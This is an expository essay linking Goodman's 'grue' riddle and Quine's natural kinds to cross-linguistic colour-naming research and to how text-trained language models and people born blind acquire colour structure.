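# Color categories across languages and the natural kinds of text-trained AI models

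## Goodman's riddle and the two meanings of "grue"

A color category is the class of shades that a color word covers. Speakers of different languages draw the boundaries of these categories in different places. English, for example, has separate words for green and blue, while many languages have a single ordinary word for both. A large language model, an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text, learns color words from many languages at once, so its predictions about new cases may depend on which categories it learned with those words. This dependence is a known problem in the philosophy of induction, the inference from examined cases to unexamined ones. In the 1940s and 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) used an invented color word, "grue", to argue that induction always relies on a choice of categories, and that neither logic nor the evidence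 determines that choice.

### The new riddle of induction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He found no argument that did, and attributed the expectation to habit. Goodman thought Hume was basically right and that the demand for a deeper justification was misplaced, because deduction cannot meet it either. People accept a rule of logic when it agrees with the inferences they already accept, and they give up an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. The rules have no further justification. For induction, the remaining task is to describe the rules that good practice follows, and Hume's account is incomplete because it doesn't explain why people form habits from some regularities and ignore others.

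The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) introduces the gap with two of Goodman's examples. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity gives us some reason to think that all copper does, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son gives us no reason to think that all the men in the room are. The two generalizations have the same grammatical form, but the one about copper is lawlike, which means that its instances confirm it and that it also covers things that are not copper but might have been. The one about third sons could only be true by accident. Goodman wanted to know what makes the difference, and his emerald example shows how hard that question is to answer.

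Suppose that a gemologist has examined a great many emeralds before some time *t*, and all of them were green. (Strictly speaking "emerald" means green beryl, so an emerald is green by definition. Philosophers have agreed to overlook this.) The gemologist's notebook seems to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman now brings in a new predicate, a predicate being a word or phrase that is true of some things and not of others:

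An object is grue if and only if either it is green and someone examines it before a given time *t*, or it is blue and no one examines it before *t*.

The definition used here comes from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the book in which Goodman set out the riddle at length. "Grue" applies to things examined before *t* just in case they are green, and to other things just in case they are blue. A grue stone does not have to change color, though readers often take it to be one that turns from green to blue at *t*. An emerald that someone examined last year and found green is grue, and after *t* it will still be both grue and green.

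An emerald examined before *t* is grue if and only if it is green. Every record of a green emerald in the notebook could therefore be replaced by an equally true record of a grue one, and the evidence fits "All emeralds are grue" exactly as well as it fits "All emeralds are green". The two hypotheses conflict over the first emerald examined after *t*, which is grue only if it is blue. With a different color or date in the definition, the same notebook would fit a prediction of red emeralds next week or yellow ones in a century. Goodman calls extending a generalization from examined to unexamined cases projection, and he calls a predicate or hypothesis projectible if it may properly be extended in this way. The riddle is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

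### Why no definition singles out "green"

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date, tying it to a particular time much as "man in this room" is tied to one place. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, took a similar approach in 1947 in reply to an early version of the puzzle. He suggested that purely qualitative properties are projectible and that properties defined solely by naming particular positions are not. He left mixed cases such as "grue" for further study.

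Goodman's answer uses a companion predicate. Something is bleen if and only if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or no one examines it before *t* and it is green. Now imagine a community whose simple, everyday color words are "grue" and "bleen". Its members and speakers of English would sort the same objects like this:

| Object | English word | Word in the other language |
|---|---|---|
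| Green, examined before *t* | green | grue |
| Blue, examined before *t* | blue | bleen |
| Green, not examined before *t* | green | bleen |
| Blue, not examined before *t* | blue | grue |

The members of this community can define the English words. For them, a thing is green if and only if it is examined before *t* and is grue, or is not examined before *t* and is bleen, as the table confirms. The definition of "blue" is the same with "grue" and "bleen" exchanged. To these speakers, "grue" is simple and "green" is an odd compound that mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two languages symmetrical in all their semantic and syntactical properties. A rule against predicates that mention dates would exclude "grue" for an English speaker and "green" for a speaker of the other language. To decide which speaker is entitled to the rule, one would already need to know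 which predicates are projectible.

Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion and science, tried to break the symmetry by asking how people apply the words. Someone can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell that it is grue without knowing whether *t* has passed. This holds even though "green" can be defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen." The difference is real for human beings, but it comes from what they can recognize by sight rather than from the grammar or meaning of the words, so an argument that relies on it is psychological, not logical.

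### Goodman's solution

Goodman appealed to history instead. His procedure begins with hypotheses of the form "All Fs are Gs" and sorts them by the evidence at a given time. A hypothesis is supported if some examined F was found to be G, violated if some examined F was found not to be G, and exhausted if no unexamined Fs remain, leaving nothing to predict. Only a hypothesis that is supported, unviolated and unexhausted remains a candidate. Before *t*, "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both meet these conditions.

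The two hypotheses also conflict, because some emeralds will remain unexamined until *t*, and such an emerald cannot be both green and grue. Goodman settles conflicts by comparing how entrenched the predicates are. A predicate's entrenchment depends on how often people have projected it, or any coextensive predicate (one true of exactly the same things), in the past. Farmers, dyers and physicians have made predictions with "green" for as long as there has been English, whereas nobody had projected "grue" before Goodman made it up. Since both hypotheses are about emeralds, only "green" and "grue" need to be compared, and the green hypothesis overrides the grue one. Later editions of the book add the proviso that the overriding hypothesis must not conflict with a still better entrenched one.

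Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if and only if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is unprojectible if it fails any of those three tests on evidence or if another hypothesis overrides it. It is nonprojectible if it conflicts with another hypothesis, both pass the tests, and neither overrides the other. Suppose every lizard examined on a certain island was green, and every lizard examined from a certain genus, always on the mainland, was brown. Then someone reports a lizard of that genus on the island. The two generalizations conflict over its color. All their predicates are well entrenched through past use, and neither generalization overrides the other, so both are nonprojectible.

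Entrenchment depends on how often people have projected a predicate, so a word that appears constantly in poems but never in predictions would gain very little. The rules are conservative, but they allow new vocabulary, because Goodman let a new predicate inherit entrenchment from an older one to which it is suitably related. He later described entrenchment as inertia modified by invention.

A more troubling objection is that entrenchment records which predicates people chose but doesn't explain why they were right to choose them, and they may just have been lucky. Goodman replied in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that the well-entrenched predicates have become the right ones by becoming entrenched. Few philosophers have been comfortable with this reply, but it follows from his view of justification. If rules of inference are justified only by their agreement with considered practice, there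 is no further standard that the practice could have failed to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, projectibility then becomes essentially a matter of the language people use and have used to describe and predict the world.

### Classes, words and translations

The clause about coextensive predicates matters when there is more than one language. Goodman wrote that what becomes entrenched is, in a sense, the class a word selects rather than the word itself. If French "vert" and English "green" cover exactly the same things, then a Norman farmer who predicted that his "vert" apples would be sour added to the entrenchment of "green", even if he knew no English. A synonym coined tomorrow would be as entrenched as "green" from its first day.

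"Grue" does not benefit in this way because it is not coextensive with "green". The two predicates apply to the same things among those examined before *t*, but coextensive predicates must also apply to the same unexamined things.

Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, published in 1982, raises a difficulty for Goodman's theory. Kripke imagined an operation called "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added numbers as large as 57, everything they have done with "plus" fits quus as well as it fits addition. Kripke asked what fact about the past makes it the case that the person meant addition. The same question applies to the Norman farmer. Every apple he called vert was also grue, so his usage up to *t* is compatible with either class. To credit his predictions to the class of green things, Goodman has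 to assume that "vert" already selected that class. His theory depends on this assumption because it takes the extensions of past words as given.

Translations often fail to be coextensive for a more ordinary reason. Vietnamese "xanh" covers both green and blue, so a bilingual dictionary may offer it for either English word. A Vietnamese speaker's prediction about xanh things adds to the record of the class of all green and blue things, but not to the record of green.

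How much a wider color word changes an inference depends on where the word appears in the generalization. "All emeralds are xanh" is safer than "All emeralds are green", which entails it, because xanh covers both green and blue. When the color word describes the subject, the wider word makes the generalization bolder. Suppose that people have tasted only the green berries of a certain bush, and that all of them were sour. "All xanh berries on this bush are sour" applies to the blue berries too, while "All green berries on this bush are sour" does not. An English speaker and a Vietnamese speaker could begin with the same berries, reason in the same way with a familiar word of their own, and expect different things of a blue berry. Neither would have made a mistake by Goodman's rules, which compare records of projection but do not specify whose records to pool.

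People can still reason about classes for which they have no short word. A Vietnamese speaker can say "leaf xanh" or "sky xanh" to generalize about only green or only blue things, just as an English speaker can generalize about things that are green or blue. Entrenchment is a theory of which classes take precedence when hypotheses conflict, and it doesn't limit the classes speakers can form.

### The linguists' "grue"

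Linguists also use "grue" for words like "xanh", which cover both green and blue. The coincidence has caused confusion, because the two uses have almost nothing in common except the colors. Calling these words "green-or-blue terms" is clearer and reserves "grue" for Goodman's meaning.

The definition of a green-or-blue term includes no date, so the term applies to green and blue stones regardless of when anyone examines them. It covers all four rows of the table above, and therefore everything grue or bleen as well as everything green or blue. The riddle comes from regrouping those rows, which does not affect a word that covers all of them. Speakers of Goodman's two imaginary languages would therefore never disagree about how to apply the term.

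The two meanings also have different histories. Field surveys have found green-or-blue terms in many unrelated languages, and their speakers have used them for centuries to make predictions about things like plants, water and weather. By Goodman's measure, such a term is well entrenched, and a supported hypothesis that contains it can be projectible. Speakers of these languages do not expect emeralds found after some date to be blue, so they are no closer than English speakers to projecting Goodman's "grue".

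Which words look compound depends on the vocabulary one starts from. A green-or-blue term looks like a disjunction in English, and so at least a little like "grue", because English has separate words for the two colors. Russian, in turn, has two ordinary words for the region that English calls blue, "siniy" for the darker shades and "goluboy" for the lighter, so a Russian speaker could describe English "blue" as a siniy-or-goluboy term. This part of Goodman's symmetry argument applies to real languages, even though their color terms don't refer to a time *t*.

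### Quine on color and natural kinds

W. V. Quine accepted Goodman's riddle but answered it differently in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). A natural kind is a grouping thought to reflect real divisions in the world, or at least one that supports reliable generalization. Quine argued that "green" is projectible because green things form a kind, and he linked kinds to similarity. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than two grue emeralds do if only one of the grue ones is green.

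Quine argued that this sense of similarity has to be partly innate, or learning could never begin. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. An animal with no prior spacing of qualities would find every new stimulus equally similar to the circle and could form no habit. Quine attributed the human spacing of qualities to natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity led them to good expectations about food and danger tended to survive and pass it on.

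Quine wrote that "Colour is king in our innate quality space, but undistinguished in cosmic circles," meaning that color has a large place in people's inborn sense of similarity but little importance in nature. *Simple Colours* (2009) opens with this line and reports that most philosophers would accept at least its second half. On the common view it describes, material things can cause sensations of red or blue but do not have the qualities people experience in those sensations.

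By color, an emerald belongs with green glass and an aquamarine with a clear sky, but mineralogists classify both stones as beryl with different impurities.

In the passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *evolution quotes quine on evolving similarity*, Quine says that a person's initial system of kinds changes with age and even "turns multiple". It moves away from the animal sense of similarity toward the standards of scientific theory, by which two things are alike insofar as one could take the other's place in what he calls the "cosmic machine". An adult has several standards of similarity and can switch between them, sorting by color at the market and by chemical composition in the laboratory.

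Quine's account gives a reason why "green" became entrenched in the first place, which Goodman's does not, but the reason has limits. Natural selection alone cannot have favored "green" over "grue", because it worked on the past. With *t* still in the future, an ancestor whose expectations followed "grue" would have eaten the same berries and avoided the same snakes as one whose expectations followed "green". Quine also used Darwin's theory, which scientists reached by induction, to explain why induction succeeds. He anticipated the charge of circularity and was not troubled by it, since he held that philosophy has no standpoint outside science from which to begin. And he admitted that he could not define similarity in terms that science would recognize. Goodman had already shown that a kind cannot be defined simply as a set whose members are more like one another than outsiders are like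 them, because that definition would include the set of all things that are red and round, or red and wooden, or round and wooden, which nobody would call a kind.

Quine's innate similarity space explains well enough why no known language has a word for Goodman's grue, which covers green things and blue things depending on a date. It does much less to explain why English has separate words for green and blue while Vietnamese has one word for both. The green shades and the green-or-blue shades each form an unbroken range of similar colors, so either could be a kind by Quine's standard. To explain why a language has one category rather than the other, we have to look at how its speakers have used their words, as Goodman's account does.

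*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a file with the initials JMC, apparently those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, begins with the remark "Some philosophical problems must be solved for successful AI; others must be evaded", and puts Quine's problem among those to evade. A language model trained only on text has no eyes and no evolved sense of similarity, and it learns from the writing of many communities whose color words pick out different classes. Which of those classes does it use when it generalizes, and do they change with the language of the prompt?

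## How human languages divide the colors

On Goodman's theory, the predictions people make with a color word depend on the set of shades it names. Linguists and anthropologists have been measuring these sets for more than half a century. They agree that the sets differ between languages, but disagree about how much and whether the differences affect anything besides naming. Their largest dataset is the World Color Survey, which covers 110 languages.

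### The World Color Survey

Work on the survey began in the late 1970s with the help of SIL International, whose linguist-missionaries live in small language communities around the world. The survey covered 110 unwritten languages from 45 families. As Kay and Cook (2015) explain in *World Color Survey*, each fieldworker received a kit of 330 Munsell chips, standard color samples arranged by hue, lightness and saturation (vividness). Of these, 320 combine 40 hues with eight levels of lightness, each at the highest saturation available. The other ten run from white through gray to black.

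The fieldworker showed a speaker the chips one at a time, in a fixed scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each. The fieldworker used the answers to identify the language's basic color terms, the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker could name every color. English "red" is a basic color term, but "scarlet" is not, because scarlet is a kind of red. The speaker then pointed to the best example of each basic term on the full array of chips. Fieldworkers tested an average of 24 speakers per language and looked for people who spoke no other language.

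Researchers usually draw the answers as a naming map. They arrange the chips in a grid, with hue from left to right and lightness from top to bottom, and color each cell by the word speakers gave most often for that chip. Each word then appears as a patch. A map of English has a green patch and a blue patch that share a border, while a language with a green-or-blue term has one patch covering both. Because the map shows only the most common answer, a chip that split the speakers 13 to 12 looks the same as one on which all 25 agreed.

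### Universal categories or local conventions

The survey began as a test of *Basic Color Terms*, a 1969 book by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay. They had studied 20 languages and concluded that the basic color terms of every language name categories from a universal set of eleven, and that languages acquire words for these categories in a partly fixed order.

In the first stage of their sequence, a language has one word for white and the warm colors and another for black and the cool ones. White then separates from red and yellow. Next, red and yellow get separate words and green and blue together separate from black, in either order. The language then has five terms, one of which covers both green and blue. After that, green and blue separate, then brown appears, and finally pink, purple, orange and gray. Kay and colleagues revised the sequence in 2009 to allow more routes, including some in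 which a single term covers yellow, green and blue.

Anthropologists objected to almost every part of the method. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies. Berlin and Kay had tested only one speaker of most of the languages. The tests took place in the San Francisco Bay area, and the speakers also knew English. Berlin and Kay also judged by eye whether the categories of different languages matched. The anthropologist John Lucy argued that this procedure guaranteed its result, because the investigator decided which "color" each foreign category counted as.

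The strongest evidence for the opposing view, relativism, which holds that color categories are mostly conventions of particular languages, came from Papua New Guinea. In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider had studied the Dani, whose language had only two color terms, and they seemed to remember colors much as English speakers do. This suggested that people share mental color categories whatever words they have. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, set out to repeat her work with speakers of Berinmo, which has five basic color terms. One of them, "nol", covers shades that English speakers would call green, blue and purple, as well as some yellows and browns.

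The tests included memory for colors. In the usual version, described in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, a participant briefly sees a color, then sees it again beside a different one and must pick the original. English speakers do better when one color is green and the other blue than when both have the same name. Berinmo speakers showed no advantage at the English boundary, but they showed one at the boundaries of their own words. Davidoff, Davies and Roberson (1999) had concluded in an earlier report on the same community, *Colour categories in a stone-age tribe*, that the results did not support universal color categories.

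Berinmo's few speakers live in an extremely remote place, so critics could doubt how representative they were. Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues (2005) therefore extended the research to the Himba, herders in southern Africa, and reported in *Color categories* that the earlier findings held there too.

### What the statistics settled

Neither side had a statistical test of whether categories cluster across languages. Kay and Regier (2003) provided one in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, using the data from all 110 languages. They first converted the chips from the Munsell grid, where steps are a poor guide to how different two chips look, to CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space where distance approximates that difference. One axis is lightness, and on the plane of the other two, the angle gives the hue and the distance from the center gives the saturation.

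They then reduced each color term to a single point. For each speaker, they averaged the positions of the chips the speaker had called by that term. They averaged these points across speakers and moved the result to the most similar chip. To measure dispersion, they took every term in every language, found the nearest term in each other language, and added up the distances. A low total means the terms of different languages lie close together.

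For comparison, they made 1,000 artificial surveys. In each one, they rotated all of a language's terms around the hue circle by the same random angle, chosen separately for each language. This kept the spacing of terms within a language but destroyed any agreement between languages. The real survey had a lower total than any of the artificial ones. Its terms also lay closer to those of Berlin and Kay's mostly industrialized languages than expected by chance. A mean of 153.3 speakers' averages fell on each chip at the center of an English color term, compared with 61.4 on each of the other chips.

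This refutes the charge that the investigators merely imagined the clusters, but the effect is modest. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi, 2013) reports that the average dispersion of the artificial surveys was only 1.14 times that of the real survey.

An average position also doesn't show where a category ends, since two words can have the same center but different extensions (the classes of things they are true of). Kay and Regier accepted that boundaries can vary a lot between languages. One analysis that Kay and Cook review looked at boundaries more directly and found that the survey's languages tend to have fewer boundaries than English but to place them where English does, so that many of their categories are roughly unions of English ones. Another found that speakers' best examples cluster even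 more tightly than the averages. Kay and Cook also report a reanalysis in which Berinmo fit the universal tendencies after all, although a few languages that nobody had put forward as counterexamples did not. Kay was an author of that reanalysis and a party to the dispute. The fit in naming also doesn't account for the Berinmo speakers' memory results.

Some researchers reject how the debate is framed. *Misconceptions about colour categories* calls it a misconception that English basic color terms correspond to universal categories at the end of a fixed sequence. Russian has two basic terms for blue and so at least twelve categories, a possibility Berlin and Kay themselves had noted.

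### Disagreement within a language

Speakers of the same language do not all use its color words in the same way. In *World Color Survey color naming reveals universal motifs and their within-language diversity*, Lindsey and Brown (2009) sorted the answers of 2,367 speakers without regard to language. They found between three and six recurring naming systems, which they call motifs, and each motif appeared in unrelated languages around the world. In most languages, speakers did not all use the same motif. Two speakers of the same language may therefore divide the colors differently, and one of them may divide them much as someone on another continent does. The range of colors that a word covers in a language is thus to some degree an average over speakers who use the word differently.

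How much they disagree depends on the color. The survey used only the most saturated chips, but *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues, 2026) included duller ones. The researchers showed 18 samples of red, yellow and green, at three levels of saturation and two of intensity, to 92 people at a university in Almaty, Kazakhstan. Participants could use any words in Kazakh, Russian or English. The researchers then translated the answers into a common list of categories and counted how often people gave a sample its expected name.

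Green scored highest, at 65.55 percent, followed by red at 45.87 and yellow at 39.06. Across the three hues, the most saturated samples scored 73.65 percent and the least saturated 25.24. Answers for yellow depended heavily on brightness. For a light, vivid yellow, 93.9 percent of answers were some form of "yellow", compared with only 4 percent for a darker sample of medium saturation. Participants described the darker yellows as brown, mustard, gray or beige. People warned about yellow mushrooms may therefore not apply the warning to a dull specimen of the same hue, because many wouldn't call it yellow.

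The scores depend partly on how the researchers sorted the answers. They counted "lime green" as green but gave "lime" and the Russian word "salatovyy" (lettuce-colored) each their own category. Adding those two categories to green would raise green's score to about 83 percent. The experiment also can't be used to compare the three languages, since only 56 of the 975 answers were in Kazakh and 694 were in Russian. It included no blue samples.

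### One word for green and blue

Kay and Regier note that most languages in the World Color Survey use one word for both green and blue. The survey's averages have an extra peak between English green and English blue, where the center of such a word's range would lie.

The difference can affect how similar people judge colors to be. When three chips run from green to blue in equal steps, with the English boundary between the second and the third, English speakers tend to see the third as the odd one out. Tarahumara, a Mexican language, lacks that boundary, and studies have found that its speakers differ from English speakers in the same general way that Berinmo speakers do. Such differences can disappear when experimenters prevent people from relying on color names, which suggests that people use the names while judging and that eyesight is much the same across the groups.

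The reason so many languages have one word for both green and blue is uncertain. BioEd Online's *Seeing blues* mentions a proposal that strong tropical sunlight yellows the lens of the eye or damages the retina, making the two colors look more alike. If so, part of the variation between languages has a physical cause, and the difference in perception came before the difference in words.

### Two words for blue

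Russian divides blue more finely than English does. It has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested whether this distinction affects even a simple visual task. Earlier experiments had relied on memory or on judgments of similarity, where people may reasonably use color names to break ties. The new task had a correct answer that remained visible throughout.

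The researchers recruited 26 native speakers of Russian and 24 of English in the Boston area, and after exclusions analyzed 21 of each. On each trial, a participant saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the two matched it exactly. The squares came from a series of 20 blues from light to dark. The wrong answer differed from the right one by two steps in the series ("near" trials) or four ("far" trials). Afterwards, the Russian speakers sorted the 20 blues into goluboy and siniy, and the English speakers sorted them into light and dark blue, so the researchers could classify each person's trials by that person's own boundary.

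Participants did 136 trials with no other task, 136 while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number, and 136 while remembering a pattern of black squares in a grid. Rehearsing digits occupies verbal processing, and the grid served as a control for the effort of doing two things at once. These are the average response times on near trials, in milliseconds:

| Second task | Russian, across the boundary | Russian, same side | English, across the boundary | English, same side |
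|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 | 900 | 914 |
| Grid pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 | 911 | 922 |
| Digits | 1,325 | 1,260 | 952 | 955 |

Without a second task, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster when the two shades had different Russian names. They kept this advantage when they had to remember a grid but lost it when they had to rehearse digits. English speakers had no such advantage in any condition, though they placed the line between light and dark blue almost exactly where the Russians did. The Russians had no advantage on far trials either. Winawer and colleagues concluded that words influence the decision while people are making it, and that the language had not permanently altered the Russians' vision. The Russians' accuracy fits this conclusion less well. On near trials without a second task, they were right 87 percent of the time across the boundary and 93 percent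 within a category, so they were faster but less accurate across the boundary. Further analyses persuaded the researchers that haste did not explain the effect.

Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, did not find the advantage at the boundary between siniy and goluboy. In their first experiment, 17 Russian speakers and 18 English-speaking controls did the matching task with 15 of the original 20 blues and 40 trials for each pair of colors, compared with four in the 2007 experiment. The Russian speakers were slower overall, at about 734 milliseconds against 622 for the controls, and were no faster at the boundary than elsewhere. A second experiment, with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow, did not find the advantage either.

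They suggest that the earlier result may reflect how hard the dark blues were to distinguish. On a light background, two dark blues can be harder to tell apart than two light blues the same distance apart in color space. Dark pairs would raise the average response time for same-category pairs, most of all in a group that already responds slowly, as the Russians in Boston did. Their own study was not an exact repetition, since most of the Russian speakers in its first experiment came from the Baltic states and had spoken a second language from early childhood. When they kept the very slow responses and assumed one boundary for everybody, they did find a small advantage.

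The largest test so far supports the same conclusion. *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination* (Vanek, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,912 participants with 80 native languages, 16 of which have separate words for lighter and darker blues. Participants chose which of two blue tiles completed a three-by-three grid. Speakers of the languages with separate words did not differ significantly from the other speakers in speed or accuracy.

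*Bilinguals perceive shades differently based on which language they are using* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study of people who speak both Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, and Norwegian, which has one. They distinguished light from dark blue faster when they were using Lithuanian. This is the closest human parallel to changing the language of a prompt, but it is weak evidence on its own against the null result from 80 languages.

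The evidence for an effect on speed is therefore weak, but the difference in naming is well established. In the first experiment by Martinovic and colleagues, Russian speakers went from an even split between the two words to three-quarters agreement in 1.32 steps along the series, while the controls, who sorted the samples into light and dark blue, took 2.01. But the Russian boundary shifted when the experimenters showed more dark or more light samples, while the boundary between goluboy and green did not. For Goodman's purposes, how speakers use the words is enough, regardless of any effect on speed.

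### The price of a vocabulary

Languages vary in how many color words they have and where the boundaries fall, yet their naming systems resemble one another more than expected by chance. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed an explanation for both facts in 2018. A good vocabulary should take little effort to use and convey a lot to the listener, but these aims conflict. They formalized this conflict using the Information Bottleneck, a principle from information theory.

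Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, set out the model. A speaker has a color in mind and wants a listener to reconstruct it. Since perception is noisy, the speaker's mental state *M* is a bell-shaped spread of probability around the target color in CIELAB. The speaker chooses a word *W* by a naming rule *q*, which gives the probability of each word for each mental state. *U* is the actual color. The best rule is the one that makes this quantity as small as possible:

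F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

The letter I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. I(M; W) is the complexity of the naming system, or how much of the speaker's mental state the word encodes. I(W; U) is its accuracy, or how much the word reveals about the actual color. The number β, which is zero or more, sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

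A fixed rule that sorts eight equally likely color chips into two equal groups, each with its own word, requires 1 bit, because the word identifies one of two equally likely halves. Sorting them into four equal groups requires 2 bits, and giving every chip its own word requires 3. Unequal groups require fewer bits than the same number of equal groups. A split into groups of two and six requires about 0.81 bits, because a listener could usually guess the word in advance.

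If perception were perfect, the accuracy of each fixed rule would equal its complexity. To add noise, place the eight chips in a ring of hues, and suppose that when the speaker has a certain chip in mind, the actual color is that chip half the time and each of its two neighbors a quarter of the time. The results, in bits, are:

| Naming system | Complexity | Accuracy | F if β = 1 | F if β = 2 | F if β = 4 |
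|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, four neighboring chips each | 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.19 | −1.38 |
| Two words, alternating around the ring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four words, two neighboring chips each | 2 | 1.19 | 0.81 | −0.38 | −2.75 |
| Eight words | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | −3.00 |

Of these five systems, the one-word system is best when β is 1, the four-word system when β is 2, and the eight-word system when β is 4. The alternating system is as complex as the other two-word system but conveys nothing, because each color is as likely to get one word as the other. The theory thus explains why color categories cover neighboring shades without assuming any particular category.

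Each value of β has a best possible score, and the naming systems that achieve these scores trace a curve showing the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that English and the languages of the World Color Survey lie close to this curve. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier repeated the analysis in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems* (2023) and found that the survey's languages range in complexity from 0.84 to 2.65 bits, about the complexity of sorting equally likely chips into two to six equal groups. A language with one word for green and blue can be as efficient as one with separate words, because it is less accurate but also less complex.

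Two different systems can also be equally complex and equally efficient. The ring of eight chips can be cut in half in four ways, and all four are equally good. Real color space is less regular than a ring, so some cuts are better than others, but many come close to the limit of efficiency. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial systems of three to ten words, placing the center of each word at random and having each word mostly cover the chips nearest its center. All the systems were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the human ones. Yet 38 percent of them did not closely resemble any language in the survey. The theory also fits languages with three color terms less well than the rest.

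Efficiency therefore rules out many naming systems but is not enough to identify the human ones. Carlsson and colleagues came closer by simulating how color names are passed down. They had pairs of small neural networks play a game of naming and guessing colors, then pass their names on to a new pair, for up to 250 generations. The resulting systems were efficient and more like human languages than the random ones were. When chains of people learned invented color words from one another, the words shifted in the same direction.

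Baronchelli and colleagues simulated populations whose members agree on names for hues by talking in pairs. When they gave the simulated speakers the human ability to tell neighboring hues apart, the naming systems of separate populations clustered about as much as those in the World Color Survey. But a convention that caught on early by chance tended to stay and constrain later ones, so some populations ended up far from the common pattern even though all the speakers had the same eyesight.

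## Color structure recovered from text alone

A language model trained only on text learns about green and blue from the other words that people write near "green" and "blue". Models trained on English text arrange color words roughly as sighted people arrange the colors, and so do many people blind from birth. Most of the early research on models measured only this arrangement, which is different from a set of categories.

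### How text carries color information

Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. English writers often call sunsets and fires red or orange but seldom green, so "red" and "orange" occur near "sunset" and "fire" more often than "green" does. A program can represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust the numbers until they help to predict neighboring words. "Red" and "orange" will then get similar lists, even if no sentence states that the two colors are alike.

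*Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* examines which sentences make it possible to learn color associations from text. Van Paridon and Lupyan began with ratings from 12 congenitally blind and 20 sighted speakers of New Zealand English, who had placed nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. They added ratings from 130 sighted Americans. They then trained fastText, a simple program for learning word embeddings, on American fiction and measured where each color word fell between the two ends of each scale. These positions predicted the participants' ratings, with a standardized effect of 0.40 for sighted participants and 0.33 for blind ones.

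Next they deleted parts of the fiction and retrained the program. Removing every sentence that contained both a color word and a word from one of the scales, such as a sentence about lips blue with cold, made no meaningful difference to the predictions. Removing sentences with a word that links the two, such as "ice" for blue and cold, weakened the predictions substantially. The second deletion removed 31 percent of the text, but losing text can't fully explain the drop, because a different deletion of 80 percent did less damage. The associations are therefore mostly indirect. "Tomato" can connect "red" with "ripe" even if the two words never appear together.

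### Color knowledge in people born blind

People who have been blind from birth are the closest human parallel to a text-trained model, although they also have other senses and can ask questions. Early evidence suggested that they know little about how colors relate. Shepard and Cooper asked six adults blind from birth and 14 sighted adults to judge the similarity of every pair among nine color names. They analyzed the answers with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. The sighted participants' map was a circle with the colors in the order of the spectrum. The blind participants' map had only two clusters, warm colors and cool colors.

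Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, used a similar procedure with 16 students blind from birth, 16 who had lost their sight later and 16 with normal vision. Each student ranked the 36 pairs of names from most to least similar. This time the congenitally blind group also produced a color circle, which reversed only gold with yellow and purple with violet. But the students in this group agreed less with one another. The two-dimensional map accounted for 44 percent of the variance in their answers, compared with 79 percent for the sighted group, and only 8 percent for one blind student.

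Only five of the 16 students said they had thought of the rainbow, the spectrum or a color wheel, and their answers did not form a better circle than the other students' answers. The students told Marmor that they had learned about color from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress for sighted people.

Shepard and Cooper returned to the question in 1992 with *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*. The results of all their totally blind participants fell outside the range for people with normal color vision, though some overlapped with those of color-blind people. Language can evidently convey the color circle, but less reliably than sight.

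Blind people also know which things are likely to share a color. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes experiments by Judy Kim and colleagues with 20 congenitally blind and 19 sighted adults. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common color for bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did. In another experiment, participants imagined finding unknown objects on a remote island, such as a green gem used for power, and estimated how likely the next object of that type was to have the same color. This is a question about projection, much like Goodman's about emeralds. Both groups expected color to be more consistent in natural objects, and in manufactured objects whose color has a function, than in other manufactured objects.

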